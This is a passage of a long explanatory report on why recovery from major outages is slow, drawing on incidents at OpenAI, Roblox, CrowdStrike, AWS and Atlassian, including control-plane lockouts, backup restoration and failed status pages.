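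Sometimes the overload also makes its trigger harder to remove. In one case, operators were restarting the servers of a Cassandra database one after another. Each restarted server needed help catching up on what it had missed from other servers that were already doing its share of the work. The overload slowed this process, and those servers stayed overloaded until it finished.

A design detail such as the length of a server's queue can decide whether the server recovers from an overload. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up waiting after five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then went back to 5. With room for 35 requests in its queue, the server recovered. With room for 150, it was still stuck when the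 simulation ended half an hour later. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, so the server answers clients that have already given up. A full queue of 35 takes three and a half seconds, which is within the clients' five-second limit.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system without a feedback loop cannot become stuck in this way in its model. Engineers can therefore look for feedback loops, although many harmless systems have them too. In 2026, some of the same researchers criticised the habit of equating metastability with overload. At a large gaming platform, they found a failure in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

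Engineers are still better at explaining these failures than at predicting them. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, wrote in May 2025 that progress in recognising and reproducing metastable failures had not yet made them easier to predict. Later that year, an AWS system that manages servers failed under its own backlog of work.

### Should repair traffic go first?

In the worked example, giving the engineers' traffic priority over everything else would have let the repair finish at once, because its ten requests are 1% of what the link normally serves in a second. Google did something similar when it lowered the priority of less critical traffic.

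Deciding what counts as repair traffic is difficult. The clients that flooded AWS's devices were on the internal network, which also hosted monitoring, DNS and authorisation. A company would very likely give those services top priority. A fault in one of them could then crowd out users, because the network would send the faulty service's traffic first. If a broken monitoring program on the example link sent 1,000 priority requests a second, no user would get through.

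Repair traffic also tends to grow during an outage, because more people open dashboards and failing programs record more errors. According to Huang and colleagues, extra logging of timed-out requests added to the overload during a 2013 outage at Spotify. Logging caused similar trouble in the incident SNAFUcatchers studied.

It helps to limit how much repair traffic gets priority. The link could reserve capacity for 50 repair requests a second and make any beyond that compete with ordinary traffic. But monitoring data could easily use all of that capacity and delay an engineer's login, so logins and emergency commands would need their own reserved share.

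Lowering the priority of other traffic also harms some users, and someone has to choose which ones. At 12:35 PM, AWS's operators switched off event delivery for EventBridge, a service that passes messages between customers' programs, to relieve the network devices. They switched it back on two hours later, but deliveries ran late until 6:40 PM.

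## What happens when a fix must pass through the broken system?

At 3:16 PM Pacific time on 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of an outage that was just beginning to affect customers. A monitoring program they were installing had overloaded their systems, and they had to remove it. The last systems recovered at 7:38 PM, more than four hours later. The company's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), attributes the very slow repair to a "locked out effect", meaning that the engineers could remove the program only through the systems it was overloading.

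### OpenAI's monitoring overloads its controls

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters and manages them with Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and replaces containers across a cluster's machines. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. The Kubernetes control plane includes API servers, which receive every request to change the cluster or look up its state. If these servers stop responding, running containers should continue, but nobody can add or remove one. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, adds that some monitoring tools stop working and that Kubernetes no longer recovers automatically when a machine fails.

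The new program collected telemetry, or measurements of a system's condition, so that OpenAI could monitor its control planes better and make its services more reliable. Every machine made requests to the API servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, suggests this was because Kubernetes does not index containers by machine. When a program looks up the containers on its own machine, the control plane may have to read the list for the whole cluster and discard most of it. If so, the total load grows with the square of the cluster's size, and a cluster of 2,000 machines would generate 400 times the load of a cluster of 100.

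That helps explain why testing found nothing. OpenAI had tried the program in a test cluster the day before, but only clusters above a certain size failed. The engineers had also checked how much memory and processor time the program would use, but not what it would do to the API servers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that overloads are hard to prevent because all the software can work correctly in tests and still fail under full load.

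DNS caching then delayed the visible effects of the failure. Programs in OpenAI's clusters find one another through DNS, which relied on the control plane. Each machine cached recent DNS answers, so when a control plane failed, programs kept using them and customers noticed nothing. The cached answers expired over the next 20 minutes, and the programs lost contact with one another. By then the installation, which took 29 minutes, had reached most of the clusters. The empty caches also multiplied the load on the DNS servers, which added to the load on the control planes.

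The caches only partly explain the fault's spread. The installation continued until 3:20 PM, although alerts went off at 3:13 and the engineers knew the cause at 3:16. OpenAI does not say why it continued for those last minutes, or whether anyone could still have stopped it. Surfing Complexity notes that a delay between a change and its effects usually makes the cause harder to find. Here the engineers found it within three minutes of the alerts, so the delay mostly gave the fault time to spread.

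Mauskop also thinks OpenAI's explanation of the DNS failure is slightly wrong. In a standard setup, a DNS server needs the control plane to start, but can answer from memory once it is running. When Render's engineers rebooted some overloaded control plane machines in January 2022, the DNS servers on those machines could not start again, and a partial failure became a full one. Mauskop suspects that OpenAI's DNS servers also restarted, because of either the overload or the attempt to relieve it. This is an informed guess, since OpenAI has not said where its DNS servers ran.

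### Three ways back in

OpenAI had tools for withdrawing a bad release, but they were no use without the control planes. Surfing Complexity quotes a line by the computer scientist James Mickens that fits the case: "I have no tools because I've destroyed my tools with my tools". The engineers tried three workarounds at the same time:

- They made the clusters smaller, so that fewer machines were sending expensive requests.
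- They blocked network access to the control planes' administrative interfaces. This kept out new expensive requests and gave the API servers time to recover.
- They gave the API servers more resources, so that they could work through the waiting requests and accept the command to remove the program.

Together these restored enough control to remove the program. OpenAI does not say how much each contributed. All of them carried risks, and Surfing Complexity quotes the safety researcher Richard Cook's remark that "all practitioner actions are gambles". For example, if Mauskop is right, adding resources to the API servers may have restarted some DNS servers that were still working.

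The first cluster recovered at 4:36 PM, 80 minutes after the engineers found the cause. The engineers moved users to healthy clusters where they could. Some of the other clusters kept having problems after the engineers regained access, because many services were trying to download what they needed at the same time.

Kubernetes can put administrators' requests ahead of those from ordinary programs, the kind of priority that would have helped engineers on a congested network. OpenAI does not say whether it used this feature. It admits that it had no way to guarantee access to the API servers under such a load, and it promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the servers under any circumstances.

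### Roblox loses its view of the fault

The games platform Roblox, with 50 million daily players, had roughly the reverse problem in October 2021. A failing control system took down Roblox's telemetry, whereas OpenAI's telemetry overloaded its control plane. The system was Consul, a HashiCorp program that keeps a directory of where each service is running. All of Roblox's internal services used a single Consul cluster, as did the software that starts containers and the software that hands out passwords to programs. Roblox (2022) says its telemetry also depended on Consul, so when Consul was unhealthy, the engineers lacked the data that would have helped them find out why.

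Roblox's engineers knew almost from the start that Consul was the problem. On the afternoon of 28 October, it was taking two seconds to record changes that normally took less than 0.3 seconds. They suspected a slow machine and replaced it. Next they suspected too much traffic and moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores, which probably made the problem worse. They restored Consul's data to an earlier state, but it slowed down again as soon as Roblox's other services reconnected. They spent much of the following day switching off every use of Consul that Roblox could do without, but Consul had failed again by 2:00 AM on 30 October. Going back to the smaller machines didn't help either.

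The engineers finally examined what was using Consul's processor time. The evidence pointed to a feature called streaming, which was meant to reduce Consul's workload. Roblox had been introducing it for months and, the day before the outage, had extended it to the service that routes traffic. Because everything had then worked for a day, the change was not an obvious cause. The engineers switched streaming off everywhere, and at 15:51 on 30 October Consul's speed returned to normal.

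Roblox says the loss of monitoring "severely hampered" the diagnosis, but it does not estimate how many hours this added. The delay can't have been longer than the roughly 50 hours between the first sign of trouble and the discovery about streaming, and it was probably much shorter. The engineers still had some measurements, including Consul's response times, and they could run diagnostic tools directly on the servers. Roblox blames the length of the outage largely on the difficulty of diagnosing the two faults deep inside Consul. HashiCorp worked out the second, in the way Consul stored its records, only in the days after the outage. Roblox also added new measurements of Consul afterwards, so its old monitoring might not have shown the problem even if it had been working.

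After switching off streaming, Roblox had to rebuild its caches before players could return. This took nine hours, partly because the deployment tool could adjust a large running system but was not designed to build one from scratch. The company then used DNS to admit players in steps of about 10%, checking the load each time. Roblox reports that the whole outage lasted 73 hours.

### CrowdStrike's correction cannot reach the machines

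Consul was slow, but engineers could still change the servers' settings. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines, and many could not stay on long enough to download the fix.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can stop the whole machine. Early on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with new settings for detecting attacks. The file supplied 21 fields of data, but the software on customers' machines was built to handle 20. As a result, the software read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checked such files before release let this one through.

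CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that were off or offline throughout were safe. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many of them crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike's own systems kept working and the corrected file was ready to download, but some machines were "unable to stay online to receive" it, according to the company's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024).

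The first step was to restart the machine again, in the hope that the download would finish before the next crash. CrowdStrike strongly recommended using a network cable, because a machine gets online considerably faster that way than over Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, somebody had to start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, or in the Windows recovery system, then delete one file, shut the machine down and start it again. Virtual machines in a cloud were easier to fix, because an engineer could detach the disk, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the file there and put the disk back.

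None of this is difficult on one machine, but the airline Delta said its staff had to repair and reboot each affected system by hand. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, put the number of servers at 40,000 and the cost at half a billion dollars in five days (Michigan Public, 2024). At ten minutes per server, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or 33 hours without a break for a team of 200. After the reboots, Delta's applications still had to synchronise with one another, and the system that assigns crews to flights took the longest.

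CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that the company introduced techniques on 22 July to automate some of the work. The next day, CrowdStrike added its own faulty file to the list of known bad files that Falcon checks in the cloud. This could rescue a crashing machine without a visit if the machine had a strong network connection.

By 24 July, more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online compared with before the update, and by 29 July about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. The 97% figure includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't measure how many of the crashed machines had recovered. For example, if the update had crashed one installation in five and 3% of all installations were still missing, 15% of the crashed machines would still have been down five days later. CrowdStrike has not given the share of crashed machines that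 had recovered by each date.

### Were the disk keys on the crashed servers?

Many companies encrypt their Windows disks with BitLocker, a Microsoft feature that protects the data if a machine is stolen. Repairing an encrypted machine from outside its normal Windows system may require a numeric recovery key. Companies often keep these keys in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users and computers, which runs on Windows servers called domain controllers. If these servers had crashed as well, a technician would need to repair one to get the key for a laptop, and might need another key to repair the server.

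The evidence that this happened is fairly weak. On the day of the outage, SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Andrew Costis of the security company AttackIQ, who warned, without citing a case, that machines "may be unrecoverable" if their keys were on a domain controller that nobody could recover. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that some organisations could not readily get their keys because of the outage, but it did not name them.

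The update crashed servers as well as desktop machines. An anonymous administrator in *An angry admin shares the CrowdStrike outage experience* reported losing about 25% of the company's PCs and 10% of its servers. Some organisations probably had their keys on servers that crashed, although a company with several domain controllers might have lost only some of those controllers.

Other organisations may have kept poor records. *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage* (Miller, 2024) describes expensive hands-on repairs at organisations that had not planned for BitLocker recovery. The day after the outage, CrowdStrike released an experimental runbook, *BitLocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024). Its publication suggests that missing keys were a common problem, but does not show why they were missing.

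The runbook also makes permanent loss look less likely than Costis feared. On many machines a security chip unlocks the disk when Windows starts, so nobody has to type the recovery key. A technician could skip the request for the key, set Windows to start in safe mode, log in as usual and delete the file. Pascal Gujer, a security researcher, told TechTarget that this had worked on a virtual machine. Microsoft's recovery tool offered a similar route, but the technician needed an account with administrator rights on that machine. A company that kept the passwords for those accounts on another system that had crashed would still have been unable to make the repair.

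### A server with no network

OpenAI had a smaller problem of the same type on 9 June 2025. A routine operating system update restarted the network software on many of the GPU servers that run its AI models. The restart clashed with another networking program and deleted the servers' routes, the instructions that tell a machine where to send its traffic. The servers lost their network connections, though they still had power and working processors. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed.

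The engineers began reinstalling the servers' software from a standard copy at 2:00 AM Pacific time, nearly two and a half hours after the trouble started. At 6:49 AM they started using automation to restart the remaining machines, and the last systems were back at 3:00 PM. OpenAI says the recovery took longer because it had no emergency "break-glass" tools for restoring the servers' network connections.

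The June outage came six months after OpenAI had promised emergency "break-glass" access to its Kubernetes API servers. That access would not have helped much in June, because a control plane cannot send instructions to a machine that has no network. An emergency route built after one lockout may be useless in the next, so the second outage does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

### AWS's automation deletes an address

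AWS's outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in an automated system meant to keep the DNS records correct for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records, and they change constantly as machines are added and removed.

Two kinds of program do the work, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). A Planner regularly produces plans, each listing the machines that should receive traffic for each address. Three Enactors, running independently in separate locations, put the plans into effect. AWS had given the Enactors as few dependencies as possible so that they could help the system recover in any situation. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

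1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use. It starts to apply plan 100 to one address after another, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B takes plan 120, quickly applies it to every address, and starts deleting plans that are much older.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the Northern Virginia region and replaces plan 120 with plan 100. It does not check again whether plan 100 is the newer one.
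4. Enactor B deletes plan 100 because of its age. The main address was using that plan, so its DNS record is now empty.

The next plan should have filled the record again, but deleting a plan that was in use had left the system in an inconsistent state, and none of the three Enactors could apply a new one. AWS ran three so that the others could carry on if one failed, but the race was possible only because there was more than one.

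New connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to DynamoDB's DNS at 12:38 AM, but they had to repair some of their own tools before they restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM. By 1:15 AM, temporary measures had reconnected several internal services and repaired "key internal tooling that unblocked further recovery". AWS does not identify the tools or say how long the engineers waited for them. The wait after the diagnosis was at most 37 minutes, though the missing tools might also have slowed the diagnosis.

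DNS caches had a different effect here than at OpenAI. Some customers' systems had stored the failed look-up, so they could not connect until the stored result expired, up to 15 minutes after the repair.

Customers also had trouble asking for help. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied customers' account information began to return invalid answers. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but had not allowed for invalid answers. As a result, the support centre turned away legitimate customers until 2:40 AM.

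### A recovery nobody had a procedure for

Most of the outage happened after DynamoDB was working again. EC2 uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to keep track of the physical servers that host its virtual machines. The program holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

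At 2:25 AM the manager began to restore the leases. There were so many that its attempts expired before it could complete them, and it added each expired attempt to the queue again. It made no progress, much like the simulated server that answered only clients who had given up. AWS says there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers carefully tried several measures. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

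The engineers lacked a tested way to recover the manager at this stage, although nothing had locked them out of it, as far as AWS's account shows. AWS already ran large-scale tests, and it promised to add tests of how the manager recovers.

The delay in starting virtual machines then disrupted two other automatic systems. A backlog of network settings left new machines without a working connection when they started. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, rely on a program that tests each machine and removes any that fail. It tested some new machines before their connections were ready, removed them, and put them back when they passed the next test. The constant switching overloaded the program and triggered an automatic response that took healthy capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. The engineers turned off the automatic response at 9:36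 AM, which restored the healthy capacity.

Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, was set up to replace machines automatically when their credentials expired. The replacements needed new virtual machines, so the process stalled halfway and left customers unable to query their data. AWS did not finish restoring these Redshift clusters until 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it repaired DynamoDB's DNS.

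### Where the fix gets stuck

In OpenAI's December outage, engineers had to apply the fix through the control plane, which was overloaded. Regaining access can be hard in such cases, but there are only a limited number of control planes to recover, and each one lets engineers correct thousands of machines with a few commands. OpenAI would have waited much less if its engineers had had a way in that the overload could not block.

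Extra access at the centre would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because their fix required the broken machine to be running. CrowdStrike had full control of its own systems and had already released the correction. The repair work grew with the number of machines, and central access could not reduce it. The machines would have needed a way to recover on their own, such as going back to the previous file after two or three crashes.

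The automatic repair system can also be at fault, as AWS's Enactors and load balancer tests were. The engineers may then have all the access they need, but they must realise that a protective system is doing the damage, turn it off and take over its job. Turning it off is also risky, since it may be the only thing dealing with real failures in the meantime. AWS left the load balancers without their automatic response for four and a half hours, until the virtual machines recovered. It also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on.

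## Why did Atlassian need two weeks to restore deleted sites?

On the morning of 5 April 2022, a maintenance script at Atlassian deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, which they use to write and share documents. A site holds everything a customer keeps in these products, and 775 customers lost access to theirs. The writer Gergely Orosz, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Inside the Longest Atlassian Outage of All Time*, estimated that the outage affected between 50,000 and 400,000 people.

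Some customers waited 14 days because Atlassian had no quick way to restore hundreds of sites at once. The company had backups, its engineers could still access their systems, and they knew the cause 52 minutes after the script that deleted the sites finished. Most of the details come from the post-mortem that Atlassian (2022) published at the end of that month.

### Good code, wrong list

Atlassian had built the features of an app called Insight into one of its Jira products and wanted to remove the old standalone app from customers' sites. One team asked another to do this, but gave it the identifiers of the sites where the app was installed instead of the identifiers of each copy of the app. The deletion script called an interface that accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning whether that was an app or a whole site.

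The engineers who reviewed the script checked which interface it called and how, and that part was correct. Other engineers ran it in staging, a separate test environment, but the identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not show what they referred to. The first run on live systems covered 30 sites and removed only the app, because those 30 identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and did belong to the app. All these checks tested the code, but the error was in the list of identifiers. Trying a change on a small group first protects the other sites only if they then get the same change.

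Monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through the same standard workflow that handles legitimate deletions. An alarm on the number of deletions per minute might have caught it. The first customer complained at 07:46 UTC, eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had almost 600 left. Atlassian declared a major incident at 08:17, 16 minutes after the script finished.

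Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, said the script also ran in the wrong mode, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. It deleted data permanently instead of marking it for deletion, which could have been reversed. TechRadar (2022) quotes Viswanath's explanation that the permanent mode existed for "compliance reasons", since companies must sometimes erase data permanently. Atlassian's full post-mortem does not mention the mode, which is odd because even the wrong list would presumably have done much less harm in the reversible mode.

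### Why the backups were not enough

Atlassian kept 30 days of backups and could restore any single data store to an earlier point. But each store held data for many customers, and more than 99.6% of Atlassian's customers were unaffected. Suppose a database holds data for 1,000 customers and the script deleted four of them. Restoring the whole database to its state before the deletion would bring back those four but erase everything the other 996 had written since. The engineers therefore had to extract the deleted customers' records from the backups and add them to the live databases without changing anyone else's data.

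They then had to do the same in other systems, because a site's data is spread across many of them. Separate stores hold the site's settings, its users and their permissions, the contents of Jira and Confluence, and the attached files. Customers' third-party apps keep their data elsewhere.

Atlassian had never automated restoring hundreds of sites into a system that other customers were using. It regularly restored one or a few customers after they accidentally deleted their own data, and it could restore all its customers into a new, empty environment after a catastrophe.

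Repeating the single-site procedure for every site was far too slow. Atlassian restored sites in groups of up to 60, according to its status page log, *Multiple sites showing down/under maintenance* (2022). Even after engineers improved the original method, each group took about 48 hours, so restoring all 883 sites in 15 groups, one after another, would have taken about 30 days. Atlassian learned to restore several groups at once but still expected to need three weeks.

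### Two ways to bring back a site

The original method created a new site for each deleted one and filled it with the old data. The new site had new identifiers, but many systems had stored the old ones in their records. Engineers had to find and change these records, and the steps often depended on one another in ways nobody had foreseen.

Apps from other companies made restoring the sites harder. Atlassian's guidance for app developers explains that an app can reject a site when the key that identifies the site changes. The app already has a record for that web address under the old key, so it refuses an installation request that lacks the right signature. This check stops a stranger from taking over a customer's data, but it also shuts out the real customer. During the outage, Atlassian had to coordinate with the vendor of every app on each site.

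On 9 April the engineers proposed putting the deleted records back under their old identifiers. Reusing the identifiers removed more than half of the restoration steps and let many of the others run at the same time.

| | New identifiers | Old identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | Over 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours per group of sites | About 12 hours per site |
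| In use | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

The second method restored about 17 times as many sites per day as the first, but it restored access for only a little more than twice as many users per day, because the sites restored by the first method had almost eight times as many users on average. Many of the sites restored by the second method were small, free or inactive. The first method's ten days also include the time Atlassian spent working out the steps and writing the automation.

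After changing methods halfway, engineers had to rewrite much of their automation, repeat tests, and manage both kinds of restoration at once. It was still probably the right decision, because it saved about a week compared with the three-week forecast. If the second method had been ready on the first day, it would have restored all 883 sites in about five days at its later pace, or somewhat longer if the big sites were slower.

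Atlassian's staff also had to test each restored site, then ask the customer to test it before letting users in. More than 450 support engineers worked in shifts on these checks, which became a bottleneck once Atlassian was restoring data faster. On 12 April, iTnews reported that the whole process took four to five days for each customer. Two days later, Atlassian said automation had halved the time its own checks took.

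The script deleted about 38 sites a minute. Atlassian restored an average of about three an hour over the next twelve and a half days, so restoring the sites took roughly 800 times as long as deleting them.

### Customers who could not ask for help

The script also deleted the contact details of each site's administrators. Atlassian still had billing and technical contacts, but many were out of date. Staff spent days rebuilding the contact list from billing records, old support tickets, backups and direct enquiries.

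Customers also had trouble contacting Atlassian, because the support form required them to log in and enter a valid site address, and their addresses no longer existed. This requirement normally keeps impostors out and sends each request to the right team, but during the outage it stopped most affected customers from filing an urgent request. Atlassian eventually advised them to choose "Billing, Payments, & Pricing" from the form's menu instead.

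Tickets that did get through often did not appear in the right queues, because the support system also sorted them by site address. Atlassian had to build new queues and dashboards inside the live system, which took several days.

On 12 April Stephen Deasy (2022), Atlassian's head of engineering, opened a public thread for questions. One customer wrote that people had gone to the forums because "we couldn't reach Atlassian any other way". Scott Farquhar, the co-chief executive, replied that the company should have been more open earlier. He mentioned, though not as excuses, that many executives had been at the company's annual conference and that Covid had hit the communications team.

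Some customers also lost Opsgenie and Statuspage, the Atlassian products they used to handle their own outages. But Atlassian knew from the start exactly which sites were missing, and it still had a working Jira, where it created a project called SITE to track each restoration. It kept app vendors informed through tickets on another of its Jira sites, as it told them at the time. Having these tools may have been partly luck, because the script also deleted some of Atlassian's own sites, around 180 by the company's first estimate. Atlassian has not said what it used them for. If its main Jira site had been among them, hundreds of people would have had to coordinate the work some other way.

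### Two recovery targets

Companies usually set two targets for recovering from a disaster. The recovery time objective (RTO) is how quickly they aim to return the data to customers. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data they are prepared to lose. If a company takes a backup at noon, loses its database at 12:40 and is running again from the backup at 17:00, it has lost 40 minutes of data and been down for 4 hours and 20 minutes. This meets an RPO of one hour and an RTO of six hours.

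Atlassian missed its recovery time objective (RTO), which its post-mortem does not specify. Constellation Research's *Atlassian Outage* reported at the time that the company claimed an RTO of six hours for its top tier of customers, and Atlassian still states that target for its cloud products. Fourteen days is 56 times as long. Restoring a single site took about 12 hours by the faster method, so Atlassian would have needed a different design as well as more staff to meet the target.

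Atlassian did meet its recovery point objective (RPO) of one hour. For most customers, engineers restored the main data stores to their state five minutes before the deletion. For 57 customers whose sites were restored early in the recovery, they chose database backups by hand without a consistent policy, and some of the restored Confluence and Insight data dated from before that point. After an audit found the mistake, Atlassian recovered the missing data, but it was still helping those customers put it back when it published the post-mortem.

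### Making deletion reversible

Atlassian's main promise was to use soft deletion everywhere. A soft deletion hides or suspends data and keeps it for a set time before erasing it. Undoing one mostly means switching the site back on. A script could probably do that for 883 sites about as fast as it had switched them off, and no one would need to extract records from backups or change any identifiers.

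In August 2022, Atlassian reported that it had designed these delays, begun introducing them, and reduced the number of services allowed to delete sites. In November, it announced a forthcoming control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. According to Atlassian's help page *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, updated in July 2026, products now have a 14-day window unless someone uses the separate process for immediate deletion.

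So sites can still be deleted permanently, and some customers want this. *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, a request on Atlassian's public tracker, reports that a site can stay suspended, or even fully accessible, after its owner has cancelled and deleted it. Permanent deletion is much less dangerous if no script can do it to hundreds of sites at once. Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions straight after the outage, pending further changes, but its later updates do not describe a permanent limit.

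Soft deletion also depends on someone noticing the mistake and reaching support in time. In *Not a good week to be an Altassian Marketplace developer*, a forum thread from about May 2025, a developer says Atlassian emailed to announce that it had deleted the team's test organisation, the account that contains its sites, for inactivity, although the team had used it the day before. The email allowed 15 days to object, so the delay gave the team a chance to save it.

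Others found it harder to object. *Atlassian sent me an email that my organization was deleted* (steverar, 2025) describes a user who could not find a suitable option on the support site and got through three days later by using forms elsewhere. Another user replied that the support form asked for an address that didn't work while a site was awaiting deletion. *Account deleted* (confluence-test888888, 2025) describes much the same obstacle. These are only a few forum posts, but they describe a repeat of the 2022 problem more than two years after Atlassian announced an emergency contact form that required no login.

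In October 2025, a larger AWS outage that began with DynamoDB disrupted Atlassian's products. Atlassian (2025) warned that customers might be unable to create support tickets, and its support site directed them to a temporary channel instead.

Atlassian also promised to practise mass restoration. In August 2022 it planned to simulate a deletion on the scale of April's in the last quarter of that year. By November its teams had only talked through such a disaster, and Atlassian had moved the hands-on exercise, with fake sites, to the next quarter. When Reyes (2024) asked about testing in *Does Jira Have Disaster Recovery Testing Plan Docs*, an Atlassian employee answered that the company tested its recovery plan every quarter in a simulated environment.

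In March 2023, forty people from 26 Atlassian teams spent eight hours discussing how they would recover from an even worse case, the loss of the company's whole platform. The discussion covered six and a half days of imagined recovery. Atlassian had found circular dependencies in the platform. For example, the deployment system needed a software store that it had itself deployed. Atlassian spent four years removing hundreds of these dependencies, and finished moving the deployment system onto a simpler platform in July 2025.

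That work would have done little for the customers who lost their sites in April 2022, because the platform itself was running normally. Atlassian's updates don't include the figure that matters most to them, which is how long it would now take to restore several hundred sites. In February 2026 Atlassian began selling a backup service for damage that customers cause themselves, such as a bulk deletion by a broken script. Setlur, in *Never lose a workday again*, gives the target for restoring one site as 12 hours.

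## What is lost when runbooks, chat and status pages fail too?

The outage of Amazon's S3, which stores files for AWS's customers, on 28 February 2017 began like Atlassian's deletions, with a wrong input to a sound procedure. S3's billing system was running slowly that morning. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, an engineer following an established playbook (a runbook) ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing uses. AWS says one of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than the engineer intended.

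The extra servers supported two other parts of S3. The index subsystem records where every object in the region is, so S3 needs it to read, list, store or delete anything. The placement subsystem allocates storage for new objects and cannot work without the index. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve any requests during the restart. Other AWS functions that rely on S3 failed too, including the launch of new virtual machines.

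Removing and replacing servers was routine at S3, but a full restart was not, and it was slow because the service had grown since the last one. The index and placement systems also could not restart at the same time, because placement needed a working index. Customers could begin retrieving files at 12:26 PM, but they could not reliably store new ones until 1:54 PM, more than four hours after the command.

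AWS could not update the entries for individual services on its status dashboard for the first two hours of the outage because the dashboard depended on S3. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lights out at Amazon*, which mistakes the outage for a power cut, found that the dashboard relied on the Virginia region alone, so customers everywhere lost their updates. AWS used Twitter and a text banner on the dashboard until 11:37 AM. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the dashboard's failure slowed the restart, but it hurt customers who were trying to work out what had happened to their own systems.

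AWS then changed the removal tool to work more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It brought forward a plan to divide the index into units, called cells, small enough for engineers to test their recovery at full size. It also set up the dashboard's console to run in several regions.

### What each tool is for

Paging software calls or texts the on-call engineer when monitoring raises an alarm. If it fails, the repair may not start until a customer complains. When runbooks are unavailable, experienced engineers can often manage without the written steps, but they also lose facts that nobody memorises, such as account numbers and the name of the person to ring at a supplier.

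Chat lets engineers share what they have found and decided, and it leaves a written record for people who join later. Without chat, two engineers may test the same idea, or one may restart a server while another is copying evidence from it.

A status page is mostly for people outside the company. Customers' engineers who see an outage posted there can stop searching their own systems for the fault, and support staff avoid thousands of identical questions. If the page fails too, the provider can often still repair its service, but each of its customers loses time.

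### AWS meets a different dependency

The change to the console did not keep the dashboard working when Kinesis, an AWS service that processes continuous streams of data, failed in November 2020. Each of Kinesis's many thousands of front-end servers kept a thread, a small running task, to communicate with each of the others. On 25 November, AWS added a fairly small number of servers, which pushed all of them past the operating system's limit on threads. The servers could no longer route requests, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020). The first alarms went off at 5:15 AM, and engineers confirmed the cause at 9:39 AM. They could safely bring back only a few hundred servers an hour, so Kinesis was not back to normal until 10:23 PM.

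The tool for posting to the status dashboard relied on Cognito, AWS's login service for apps, which sent records of its own use to Kinesis. Cognito did not need these records to log people in, and AWS had designed it to hold them for a while if Kinesis failed. But a hidden bug made Cognito's servers stall once too many records had built up, which could stop people logging in.

AWS had a backup tool for posting updates, which had very few dependencies and worked as expected. But it required more manual work and support staff did not know it well, which caused several delays early in the outage. AWS does not say how long the delays were. Staff also sent notices to affected customers' private dashboards and put a banner on the public one. Afterwards, AWS began training its support engineers on the backup tool regularly. That seems the right response, since the tool worked but staff lacked practice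 with it.

Many customers had also lost their own alarms. CloudWatch, the AWS service that stores customers' measurements and raises alarms on them, relied on Kinesis and could not process the vast majority of measurements for more than twelve hours. Its alarms switched to an "insufficient data" state. A customer who had asked to be paged only when the error rate passed 5%, for example, might not have been paged. AWS has since changed CloudWatch to keep the most recent three hours of measurements in its own data store.

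A year later, congestion on AWS's internal network made it harder to switch the status page to a standby region. AWS had fixed each earlier dependency, but the next outage involved a different one.

### Google Cloud's page stays green

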